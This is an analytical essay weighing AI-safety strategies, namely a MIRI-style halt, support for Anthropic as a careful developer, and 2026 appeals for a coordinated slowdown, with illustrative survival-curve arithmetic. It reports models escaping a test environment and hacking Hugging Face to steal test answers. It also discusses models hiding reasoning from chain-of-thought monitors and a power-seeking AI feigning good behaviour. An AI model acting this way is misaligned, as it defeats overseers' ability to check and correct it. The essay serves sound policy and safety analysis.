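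Karnofsky takes encouragement from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Many campaigners had been urging individuals to become vegan, and probably hoped that factory farming would eventually be illegal. Advocates it funded asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to sell only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, and Karnofsky guesses that at least half kept their promises. He says laws would have achieved more, but companies were far easier to influence. He also says AI companies are bigger and probably more willing to ignore protesters. The cases also differ because hens benefit from each promise a company keeps, while a precaution against extinction may achieve little if one powerful developer refuses to take it.

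The race to the top works largely through recruitment. In Karnofsky's account, many talented people join Anthropic because they want to work on safety, and their talent helps the company remain competitive despite the safety tax. Rivals that want the same people have to become more responsible, and may invent new precautions. He suggests that eight or nine out of ten talented, safety-minded people should join the most responsible company they can find. If most of them went to the worst companies instead, a good safety record would no longer help a company recruit.

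A developer can also try out rules that regulators might later impose. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with the research nonprofit METR to help develop what Anthropic calls a responsible scaling policy. Such a policy links each dangerous ability to a safeguard. For example, if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, its developer would make the safeguards hard to bypass. If a model could do AI research on its own, the developer would have to make a strong public case that it had contained the risk from misaligned AI. Anthropic says such governance should be "exportable". It also hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards before launching new models.

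Many people took these policies as promises to stop regardless of what competitors did. Karnofsky says he never intended that, and that METR's original materials included an escape clause for a company whose rivals were going ahead with equally capable and poorly protected models. The clause makes sense if the policy is a draft of a law that would eventually bind everyone. Until a government passes that law, the public can rely only on the company's willingness to follow the draft.

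A careful developer can publish evidence of danger even if rivals copy nothing it does. A frontier developer can see how its most capable models behave in tests and how customers use them. Anthropic, for example, built Clio to study patterns of use while protecting customers' privacy. Karnofsky expects that if politicians come to take AI risk much more seriously, it will most likely be because of new evidence, such as a scientific consensus about alignment or a serious incident whose cause people understand. A careful developer might therefore supply some of the evidence that MIRI needs to persuade governments.

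Karnofsky also describes how this could fail. An AI that wanted power might do best by behaving perfectly and waiting while people put it in charge of more and more. Researchers might find hints of deception inside the model, but they would probably have nothing convincing to show a government.

Companies can also contribute to policy debates in ways that nonprofits may not. Nonprofits seem more neutral, but politicians often want to know how a law would affect business, and Karnofsky thinks a company can sometimes answer with more authority. That authority is limited, and Carlsmith writes that Anthropic needs to choose carefully when to use its "crying danger" points. Karnofsky believes that if Anthropic had supported a licensing system for AI when many safety advocates wanted one, it would have lost credibility without getting the system. He declined to judge whether the company is vocal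 enough now. Carlsmith thinks he might push harder for regulation than Anthropic does, and would be more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. MIRI thinks only the full message will move policymakers, so it would see Anthropic's caution as part of the problem.

Finally, a developer that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety. Carlsmith's list of useful actions includes switching at the right time to a huge amount of automated alignment research. Karnofsky imagines a few months when AIs are roughly as capable as humans and developers can run enough copies to do thousands or even millions of person-years of work. The AIs could study alignment, measure the risks, and design ways for rivals to verify each other's promises. A developer whose competitors were only weeks behind would find it hard to spend those months on anything except staying ahead.

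### Why Karnofsky expects partial success to count

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the most reckless frontier developer might determine the outcome. Other companies could copy Anthropic's methods, but one that didn't could still build an AI that caused a disaster.

Karnofsky replied that the side with more resources usually wins. Suppose the three leading companies take moderate precautions, a weaker group takes fewer, and some developers take none. Most of the powerful AIs would then run the economy and help people detect and stop the rogue ones. He pointed out that criminals face fewer constraints than the police, but societies mostly preserve the rule of law. He considers biological weapons the most worrying exception, because a small group might cause enormous harm before anyone could respond.

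If Karnofsky is right, several reasonably well-behaved systems could contain a badly behaved one. A careful company then wouldn't need an AGI powerful enough to shut down every rival, which was the hardest step in Yudkowsky's 2017 plan. But the less responsible companies have to be behind. If they aren't, Karnofsky says, "we do have a problem". The leading systems must also be on humanity's side. He accepts that if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, people would be in serious trouble.

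When Wiblin asked how well humanity was handling the arrival of AGI, Karnofsky gave it a score close to zero out of ten. 80,000 Hours summarises his view as roughly even odds that things will go well even if people remain reckless. In the conversation he sounded slightly more hopeful, calling a good outcome probable. He compared the situation to COVID-19, when he thought most government policy was poor but scientists developed vaccines quickly. He said good odds would not excuse the recklessness.

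Karnofsky is optimistic partly because he thinks an AI can be misaligned without seeking power. Humans have many selfish desires, but most don't try to take over the world, and they do a great deal of useful work. He thinks AIs of roughly human ability could be similar. He also thinks that by 2023 GPT-4 had passed the level that earlier writers called the "village idiot". Those writers expected AI to move quickly from there past Einstein, but by July 2025 researchers had spent more than two years studying systems that were capable enough to be informative and too weak to take over. Developers were still training models mostly on fairly short tasks, which gave the models little practice at accumulating power. Karnofsky expected the tasks to get longer and was not confident that this advantage would last.

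Karnofsky therefore rejects the logistic success curve, on which modest improvements barely help a project whose chance of success is very low. He said he had tried hard to understand the view behind it and failed. As he reads it, the curve assumes that an AI will ruthlessly reshape the world to satisfy some goal, so any goal but exactly the right one is fatal. If AIs can instead have a mixture of moderate desires, including some reluctance to lie or hurt people, many outcomes fall between perfect alignment and extinction. The comparison with humans supports this best for AIs of about human ability. Karnofsky admits that the argument is harder to make for much more capable systems, so his hope depends on people getting enough useful work out of the weaker ones first.

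### Premise by premise

MIRI's six premises each have a counterpart in the case for a careful developer, and the two sides share a third of them.

| MIRI's premise | Premise of the case for a careful developer | Who rejects MIRI's premise |
|---|---|---|
| One failed project anywhere is enough to kill everyone | One failure could kill everyone, but better-behaved AIs with more resources would probably contain it | Karnofsky |
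| No project is adequate | The same | Nobody |
| None can become adequate in the time available | Luck, or a few months of work by human-level AIs, might be enough | Karnofsky; Carlsmith thinks it might be enough but would not count on it; Anthropic left the question open in 2023 |
| Improvement short of adequacy barely helps | Cheap precautions and better evidence improve the odds | Karnofsky and Carlsmith; Anthropic, except in its pessimistic scenario |
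| One developer stopping does not stop the rest | The same, and less careful people would then lead | Nobody |
| A halt is more attainable than adequacy | A halt would be better, but people should not rely on getting one | Carlsmith and Karnofsky reject a strategy that depends on it |

The case for backing the most careful developer depends most on the claim that more care lowers the chance of failure even if the project remains inadequate. Someone could believe that one failed project would kill everyone and that no project will be adequate in time, and still back the most careful developer if that lowered the chance of failure from 60% to 50%. But if care makes no difference until a project is nearly perfect, the case fails even if its other premises are true.

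Karnofsky defends at length the shared premise that careful developers would achieve little by stopping on their own. He thinks many developers either don't believe in the danger or don't mind it, so the AI race isn't the prisoner's dilemma that many people picture, in which every developer would like to slow down but fears that the others won't. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would attract the investment and much of the talent. He also thinks Anthropic's rivals would celebrate if it announced that it was leaving the race.

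MIRI starts from much the same observation but argues that if developers won't restrain themselves, governments must restrain all of them. Karnofsky's point is a good argument against expecting voluntary restraint, but a weak one against a ban, since a law can bind a developer who thinks it unnecessary.

### Costly good deeds and scarce people

Carlsmith is wary of relying on Anthropic to take the useful actions he lists when they would seriously damage its business, and especially when they would cripple it. Anthropic can publish safety research or share a precaution with little harm to its business, and may attract recruits by doing so. But it could lose most of its revenue if it gave up a lead to work on alignment, or told the world that its own product is too dangerous to develop. These last two actions would matter most if the danger is as great as Carlsmith thinks.

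Anthropic's release of a new version of its responsible scaling policy in February 2026 fits his warning. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports the company's main argument in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*: if Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

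Karnofsky, who advocated the change, had already told 80,000 Hours that some companies' commitments were unreasonable, and that people who trusted an AI company because of a single promise were setting themselves up for disappointment. He recommended looking at everything a company has done, or not trusting any of them. The revision follows from the reasoning behind the calculated bet, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold Anthropic to. As long as a careless rival is close behind, the company can use the same reasoning to justify going ahead with almost anything.

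Karnofsky said he would personally want to leave the race and do safety research if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of aiming to. If nobody could tell what the AI's aims were, he would ask whether a pause might lead to regulation or persuade other companies to stop, or whether they would just laugh and carry on. He also said a dangerous AI might hide its aims until it was too late. In that case, the decision to stop would depend on a political forecast made by people who would lose a great deal of money by stopping.

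Carlsmith also worries that Anthropic is absorbing too much AI safety talent. People who work together may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise their employer, and some of them would do more good in governments, nonprofits or other AI companies. If Anthropic fails, much of the field's effort could fail with it. He admits that he is adding to the problem by working there. His main defence is that this particular job suits him better at Anthropic than elsewhere.

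Two of the benefits Karnofsky hopes for are in tension. A careful company gains its recruiting advantage by gathering safety-minded people, but its rivals need some of those people in order to adopt its methods. Karnofsky takes seriously an argument from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, that a handful of them could make a very big difference inside a company. He still sends only one or two in ten to the companies that seem to need them more, partly because those who have tried working there seem to have been disappointed.

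### Supporting a halt without relying on one

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both support a halt in principle. Carlsmith calls ways of limiting frontier AI development or stopping it indefinitely "capability restraint". He wants the world to make sure nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, and he thinks Anthropic should be ready to take part. He adds that restraint could make other dangers worse, such as an extreme concentration of power. Karnofsky says that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development, at least for a time, and then demand a very strong safety case before anyone continued. He hopes campaigners for strict international regulation succeed, although he thinks some are ineffective.

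Carlsmith disagrees with MIRI about what to do in the meantime. He does not want to rely entirely on a very long pause, and points out that many proposals for a shorter one are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He also denies that Anthropic should shut down on its own now, though he thinks the time may come for it to leave the race.

The inequality in the argument for a halt treated campaigning and improving a developer as separate uses of effort. Carlsmith thinks that working inside a company can serve both purposes, because a company can share evidence of danger and support regulation. Let *i* be the amount by which a given effort inside the company raises the probability of a lasting halt. As before, *h* is the amount by which the same effort spent on campaigning would raise it, *g* is the gain in humanity's chance of survival from a halt, and *c* is the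 direct gain from making the developer more careful. Working inside is then the better choice if

*c* + *i* × *g* > *h* × *g*.

If insiders do almost as much for a halt as campaigners do, even a small *c* justifies joining the company. MIRI could reply that *i* is negative, because a respected developer that keeps building may reassure governments that the race is under control. A commenter on Carlsmith's post thought his concessions fully justified not working at Anthropic, and that he could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith does not claim to have settled the matter. He took the job partly to learn how frontier development works from the inside, and hopes he will say so and leave if he comes to think it was a mistake.

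## The middle position: continue for now and prepare a coordinated slowdown

Some people who agree that no developer is adequate would let development continue while governments and companies prepare a coordinated slowdown. All the leading developers would agree to slow down or pause temporarily, and their compliance would be verified. People who hold this position want neither an immediate halt nor to depend on one careful company. In 2026 the idea spread from safety researchers to the heads of the largest AI companies.

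### Conditional pauses in 2023

Karnofsky described a version of this position in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He put the chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and carried on roughly as they were. If it had been up to him, the world would have immediately paused larger training runs, work on better algorithms, and production of the chips most useful for training. The pause would end when people could see how to go a little further at negligible risk, and a new one would begin before the next dangerous step. He thought this cycle could plausibly last for decades.

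He was less sure about campaigning for a pause, because campaigners might get only part of what they wanted. Governments might ban large training runs, for example, while chip production and algorithm research continued. When the ban ended, developers could use the new chips and ideas at once, and AI might advance much faster than if nobody had paused. He guessed that an American law freezing training runs at their current scale would probably still do good, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. Weakly enforced executive orders that the next president would probably cancel seemed to him worse than no action.

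Karnofsky therefore favoured company policies that set conditions for pausing. People could accept these policies even if they disagreed about how close the danger was, because someone who expects no dangerous AI for fifty years gives up little by promising to pause when it arrives.

Another contributor to the 2023 debate wanted regulators to impose such conditions. Developers would have to stop improving a system once tests showed it had reached a set level of risk, and could continue only after showing they had dealt with that risk. The trigger might be an AI that could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself without human help. Pausing later would give safety researchers more capable models to study, and might make a longer pause possible because the evidence of danger would be clearer by then. The contributor conceded that a simple ban is easier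 to explain and harder to game.

The 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought AGI labs should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The survey question did not specify how dangerous the capabilities had to be.

A commenter in the same debate objected that a pause agreed only after the warning would come too late. Climate treaties take a decade or more to arrange, and a nuclear treaty between two countries usually takes three or four years to negotiate, after years spent getting talks started. The appeals of 2026 address this problem, dealing mainly with how to build the means for a slowdown and much less with when to use them.

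### Three appeals in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Favaro and Clark say that Anthropic has not reached that point, but that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. Claude is still weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude for a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Claude's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice had been good, the figure was only about 20%.

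Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that alignment research and institutions can keep up, but they do not ask anyone to use it yet. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic promised to research the systems needed for this and organise talks with policymakers and other companies. It expects that it would slow down or pause if such systems existed and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

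Company policies in 2023 made pausing depend on what a model could do, while Anthropic's condition in 2026 depends on what its competitors do. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a credible agreement must also specify what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but leave all three questions open. They also admit that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier verification regimes took decades to build.

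In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in late July, employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They named no trigger and no method of verification. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they did not ask any company to slow down at that time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

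Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Senior people were more likely to sign. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement and OpenAI helped shape its wording, so it was not a revolt against management.

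The signatories disagreed about what the tools were for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. One of his colleagues signed but opposed any stop and promised to fight a permanent pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to begin designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

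Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than either text in *An Alien Mind* (2026). His main worry is that developers are losing a way of checking what their models are doing. Reasoning models work through a problem in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions, and then monitors the text for warning signs. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and they are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.

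He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hopes developers will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards that each must meet before continuing. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards. He also wants governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority. The slowdown would be triggered by a lack of confidence in safety, but he doesn't say how to measure that confidence.

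Pachocki also says that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He is asking for rules that would restrain his own company while it continues the work he wants to pace. Fortune (2026) reported some signs of how much time might remain. OpenAI said that its agents still needed human help at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and that people still set its research priorities.

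Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei published his own call to pace frontier AI development. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed its direction within nine hours, but that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Sponsors of three state AI laws had already called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework at once, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

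### How a prepared slowdown differs from a halt

MIRI's proposal is much more specific. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the figure California uses to define a frontier developer. The limit is deliberately below what some companies were already using in 2025. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to an international agency before starting them. Governments would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities the agency monitors.

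| Proposal | Timing | Scope | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Once verification works and others near the frontier join | Frontier development, slowed or paused temporarily | Development continues |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Build the tools now, with no date for using them | Automated AI research | Development continues |
| Pachocki | Voluntary slowdowns soon, mandatory safety bars later | Scaling beyond what developers can show to be safe | Development continues until the bars exist, then stops for anyone who fails them |
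| MIRI's annotated treaty | As soon as states adopt it | Large training runs, chip clusters and some research | Development stays banned unless the agency allows an exception |

The difference in defaults matters most when people disagree about the evidence. Under MIRI's treaty, someone who wanted to train a larger system would need two-thirds of the agency's executive council to approve an exception, while under Anthropic's proposal, someone who wanted to stop would have to persuade several rival companies and their governments. Pachocki's safety bars would eventually put the burden of proof on developers too. If no developer could meet them, the result would be much the same as a halt.

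A slowdown can also allow a lot of change. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox note in their introduction to an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. MIRI's treaty would stop development long before that.

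The first steps of the two approaches overlap, because a halt and a slowdown both require some way to locate chips and check what people do with them. MIRI's off-switch is close to what the July signatories requested. The practical disagreement is about whether to ask for the brake or for the stop. Suppose that some effort spent on campaigning raises the probability of a lasting halt by *h*, as before, and that the same effort spent on preparation raises the probability of having a working brake by *b*. Let *u* be the probability that people who had the brake would apply it in time and keep it on. If stopping later helped as much as stopping now, preparation would be the better use of effort when

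*b* × *u* > *h*.

The events of 2026 suggest that *b* is larger than *h*. More than 1,200 employees and two leading companies quickly agreed to ask for the tools, and few of them would have signed a demand to stop. MIRI's main argument against the middle position is that *u* is small.

### Whether anyone would brake in time

In a footnote to the annotated treaty, MIRI discusses governments that would rather take smaller steps first and keep the option of shutting down AI research later. MIRI does not recommend this, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and is not confident that matters will become much clearer before it is too late. Its technical governance team still works on such proposals in case governments choose them.

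The annotations give another reason to distrust triggers. MIRI would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so the treaty limits computing power instead. A trigger that depends on capabilities can go off only after somebody has built a system that has them, and the warning would be useless if that system could already hide its abilities or escape.

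Supporters of conditional pauses can set the trigger low enough to go off well before a system can do serious harm. They can also point to a warning that came early. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody died, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

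But the incident also shows why a warning may not be enough. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought it might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company had promised to stop until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold can leave the question open while its rivals keep working. For *u* to be high, developers need to agree on the threshold in advance and let an outsider decide when a model has crossed it. Pachocki would let outsiders enforce his safety bars but does not say where to set them, and the other two appeals specify neither the threshold nor who would enforce it.

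Soares, now MIRI's president, had a related complaint about the July statement: he called it progress but thought the signatories were still "softpedaling". He wanted them to write that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. He also doubted that security measures and oversight, two of the things the signatories wanted time for, would do much against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was better, but replied that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Mowshowitz is probably right, but a government that built the tools would still have to settle the disagreement that the wording avoided.

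### How long a slowdown could last

A coordinated slowdown may not last, even if it starts in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. Both stop advancing their AI, but their stocks of computing power keep doubling every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed could catch up. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it resumed after two years.

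The leader must notice the cheating and respond within that window. As the window shrinks, each side must spend more on monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive when the window falls to 6.89 months, and the pause stops being worthwhile 18.9 months after it began. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out a voluntary agreement from the start. If both countries also did verified safety research during the pause, it could last 25.5 months.

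Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast. Even the most favourable is about half the five years that Plan A requires. Limits on chip production would extend the time available. Karnofsky included them in the ideal pause he described in 2023, but none of the three 2026 appeals mentions them.

Past agreements also offer little help with Anthropic's question about what should lift a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and found that none specified what would have to be true for the agreement to end. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but AI companies could spend the pause preparing to race when it ended, much as Karnofsky feared. A panel of experts could judge when it was safe to continue, but governments might not accept its view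 of the risks.

Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. This would let governments begin a pause before they agreed on how to end it. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. MIRI could object that this would let every government leave lawfully within months.

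### Companies that ask others to restrain them

Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June appeal as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was also moving toward a listing. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

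The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that held everybody to the same pace could protect the leaders from challengers. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that publicly putting safety first may be the companies' only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. But a slowdown would also hurt companies whose investors are paying for rapid growth. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, a statement that at least carries a financial cost. The companies' motives are mainly a reason to keep them from deciding what triggers a slowdown, and do not show that a slowdown would be a mistake.

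Sacks also overlooks antitrust law in his challenge. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, reported nine days after the four leaders' statements, that accuses their companies of coordinating to slow AI development. Whether or not this suit has merit, companies that agree on a pace without a government's approval risk similar ones. Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that President Trump has pushed back against a slowdown. The US government, whose help the July signatories asked for and most needed, therefore seemed disinclined to give it.

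Even with that approval, competition from China would limit how long American companies could slow down. Amodei had earlier dismissed a substantial AI slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he argued that democracies could slow down by up to their lead over China. Finke puts that lead at about seven months. Gan's model suggests that a slowdown might last somewhat longer than that, since a follower that learns mostly by copying has less to copy once the leader stops. A slowdown without China could probably last about a year at most, so all three appeals depend on an international agreement for anything longer.

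### The need for AI in defence

Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems. Later, defenders may need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time or to protect people from engineered diseases. He still says this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and calls racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes.

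Some of Anthropic's evidence supports him. Favaro and Clark report that one of the company's models found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that defenders now have more trouble repairing flaws quickly enough than finding them. A more capable model would find still more flaws. A pause in training would give people time to repair the ones they already know about, and defenders could keep using existing models during the pause.

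The argument from defence is much stronger against a partial slowdown than against a verified pause. If one country or company kept training in secret, the others would face better attackers without better defences. A verified pause would hold back both attackers and defenders, though it could not remove the dangerous models that people already had.

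## Whether partial adequacy changes the odds

Choosing between a halt, a slowdown and support for the most careful developer requires some idea of how much extra care improves safety. Yudkowsky's logistic success curve from 2017 implies that extra care adds almost no safety until a project is close to adequate. He described the curve in words. Writing it as a formula makes it easier to see what each side has to believe, although nobody has measured any of the quantities in it.

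### The curve as a formula

Let *x* be how careful a project is, on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10, and let *s* be the chance that humanity survives if that project builds AGI first. The logistic curve is

*s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *m*))).

The midpoint, *m*, is the level of care at which the chance of survival is 50%. The steepness, *k*, sets how fast the chance rises around the midpoint. Suppose *k* is 2 and a project raises its care from 2 to 4.

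| Midpoint | Survival at care 2 | Survival at care 4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 0.03 points |
| 4 | 2% | 50% | 48 points |

The improvement multiplies the odds of survival by about 55 in both rows, but with a midpoint of 8 the odds start so low that the improvement makes little difference.

The pessimistic result also depends on the curve's steepness. With a midpoint of 8 but a *k* of only 0.5, the same improvement raises survival from about 5% to 12%. Karnofsky objects mostly to the steepness, because he expects survival to rise gradually with care. Partial improvement barely helps only if the midpoint is far away and the curve is steep.

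### What a better chance of winning is worth

Similar arithmetic can compare strategies. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose humanity has an 85% chance of survival if governments impose a lasting halt. Without a halt, the most careful developer has a 25% chance of building AGI first. If *v* is the chance of survival when it does, and *r* the chance when a rival does, then survival without a halt is

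0.25 × *v* + 0.75 × *r*.

If supporters can raise the careful developer's chance of being first by 10 percentage points, to 35%, the chance of survival rises by 0.10 × (*v* − *r*). Dividing this by the gain from a halt shows how much more likely a halt would have to become to raise the chance of survival by the same amount.

| | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Survival if the careful developer is first | 2% | 80% |
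| Survival if a rival is first | 1% | 60% |
| Survival without a halt | 1.25% | 65% |
| Gain from the 10-point rise | 0.1 points | 2 points |
| Gain from a certain halt | 83.75 points | 20 points |
| Equally valuable rise in the chance of a halt | 0.12 points | 10 points |

In the pessimistic case, campaigners do as much good as the developer's supporters if they raise the chance of a halt by about one in 800. In the optimistic case they have to raise it by one in ten, which would be hard for any campaign. The careful developer's advantage in care is similar in both cases, between a third and a half of a point on the ten-point scale when *k* is 2. The required increases differ so much mainly because the developers are on different parts of the curve in the two cases.

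The optimistic case also depends on how rivals respond, since supporting one developer may cause the others to hurry. If faster racing lowers the chance of survival by 2 percentage points whoever wins, to 78% and 58%, then overall survival with the careful developer's improved chances is 65%, the same as without any support. Supporters would therefore have to know to within a couple of points how much the added racing lowers survival, and nobody can measure that so precisely.

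Supporters might do better to make the developer more careful than to help it win. With a midpoint of 4, raising its care from 2 to 4 increases the overall chance of survival by about 12 percentage points, even if it has only a 25% chance of being first. If the developer is already at 4 and its rivals are at 2, raising its chance of winning by 10 points adds about 5. Someone who believes in the optimistic curve therefore has good reason to ask a company for better precautions before giving it more money or computing power.

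### Five per cent or fifteen

People who disagree about the curve seldom state their disagreement in numbers. One exception is in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an essay by Ray, a critic of Anthropic. The disagreement there is over the chance that aligning superintelligence is so hard that the world would need to pause for ten years or more.

Ray's argument for such a long pause starts from Soares's idea that adding people cannot speed up some research. One person has to think for a long time and combine many concepts, which has taken decades in the past. Ray suspects that alignment needs this kind of research because people would have to define abstract goals precisely enough that an AI would still pursue them correctly once it understood the world far better than its makers did. Philosophers have argued for thousands of years about some of the concepts involved.

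Ray puts the chance that aligning superintelligence is "Real Hard" at 60% or more. Ray considers an estimate as low as 15% reasonable, but says that even then it would be "pretty crazy" for Anthropic to be as oriented around racing as it is. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that a 15% chance would matter to the decision but put it at about 5%. He later said 2–5%, while allowing that alignment might well take years of research or more with stronger models. Ray conceded that at 5% it would be unclear whether misalignment was a worse danger than misuse of AI.

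The illustrative model gives some idea of how much this disagreement matters. Suppose the pessimistic case applies if the world needs a long pause, and the optimistic case applies otherwise.

| Chance that the world needs a long pause | Rise in the chance of a halt worth as much as a 10-point better chance for the careful developer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2 points |
| 15% | 5.8 points |
| 60% | 1.5 points |

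On these numbers, moving from 5% to 15% makes a halt more attractive, but not overwhelmingly so. Moving to Ray's 60% has a much larger effect. The 15% figure is therefore a less decisive dividing line than Ray and Hatfield-Dodds thought, at least for choosing between these two strategies, though they were partly discussing whether fear of authoritarian states justifies a race. The model also assumes that a halt would last long enough. If campaigners could get only a one-year pause, it would do little good in the world where ten years are necessary, and they would do better to judge it by what it achieves in the easier world.

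### Why an estimate of doom is not enough

Public estimates of the chance of catastrophe usually don't include how much more careful development would change it. The critic who commented on MIRI's 2024 strategy put the chance of extinction this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% if there is no global pause. An 80% chance of extinction leaves a 20% chance of survival, which isn't necessarily the bottom of the success curve. If that 20% describes a single project partway up a steep curve, a fivefold improvement in the odds would raise it to about 56%.

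It could also describe uncertainty about which curve is right. Suppose two people both put survival at about 20% for a project at care 2, again with a *k* of 2. One is sure of the curve and thinks the project is on its slope, so they expect that raising care to 4 would lift survival to about 93%. The other thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, with a midpoint of 0, and an 80% chance that the midpoint is 8. They expect the same improvement to add less than half a percentage point, because the project would probably survive anyway in the first case and fail anyway in the second. Two people who agree on the probability of doom can therefore disagree about whether to support a careful developer.

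Such disagreements seem to come from different assumptions about AGI. The commenter doubted that AGI would be a single agent able to hide its real goals from everyone, that it would improve itself until it could do almost anything, and that its goals would have almost nothing to do with what its makers had trained it to want. If these assumptions are wrong, a mistake is more likely to be limited, and people may be able to correct it. Another commenter added that early MIRI arguments had made obedient, helpful AI sound hard to build, whereas language models mostly do what people ask.

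This second point matters, but less than it may seem. As Ray understands it, people who think like MIRI never considered human values themselves the hardest part. They thought it was harder to give an AI any goal that it would keep as it became much more capable. A chatbot's polite behavior provides little evidence about that.

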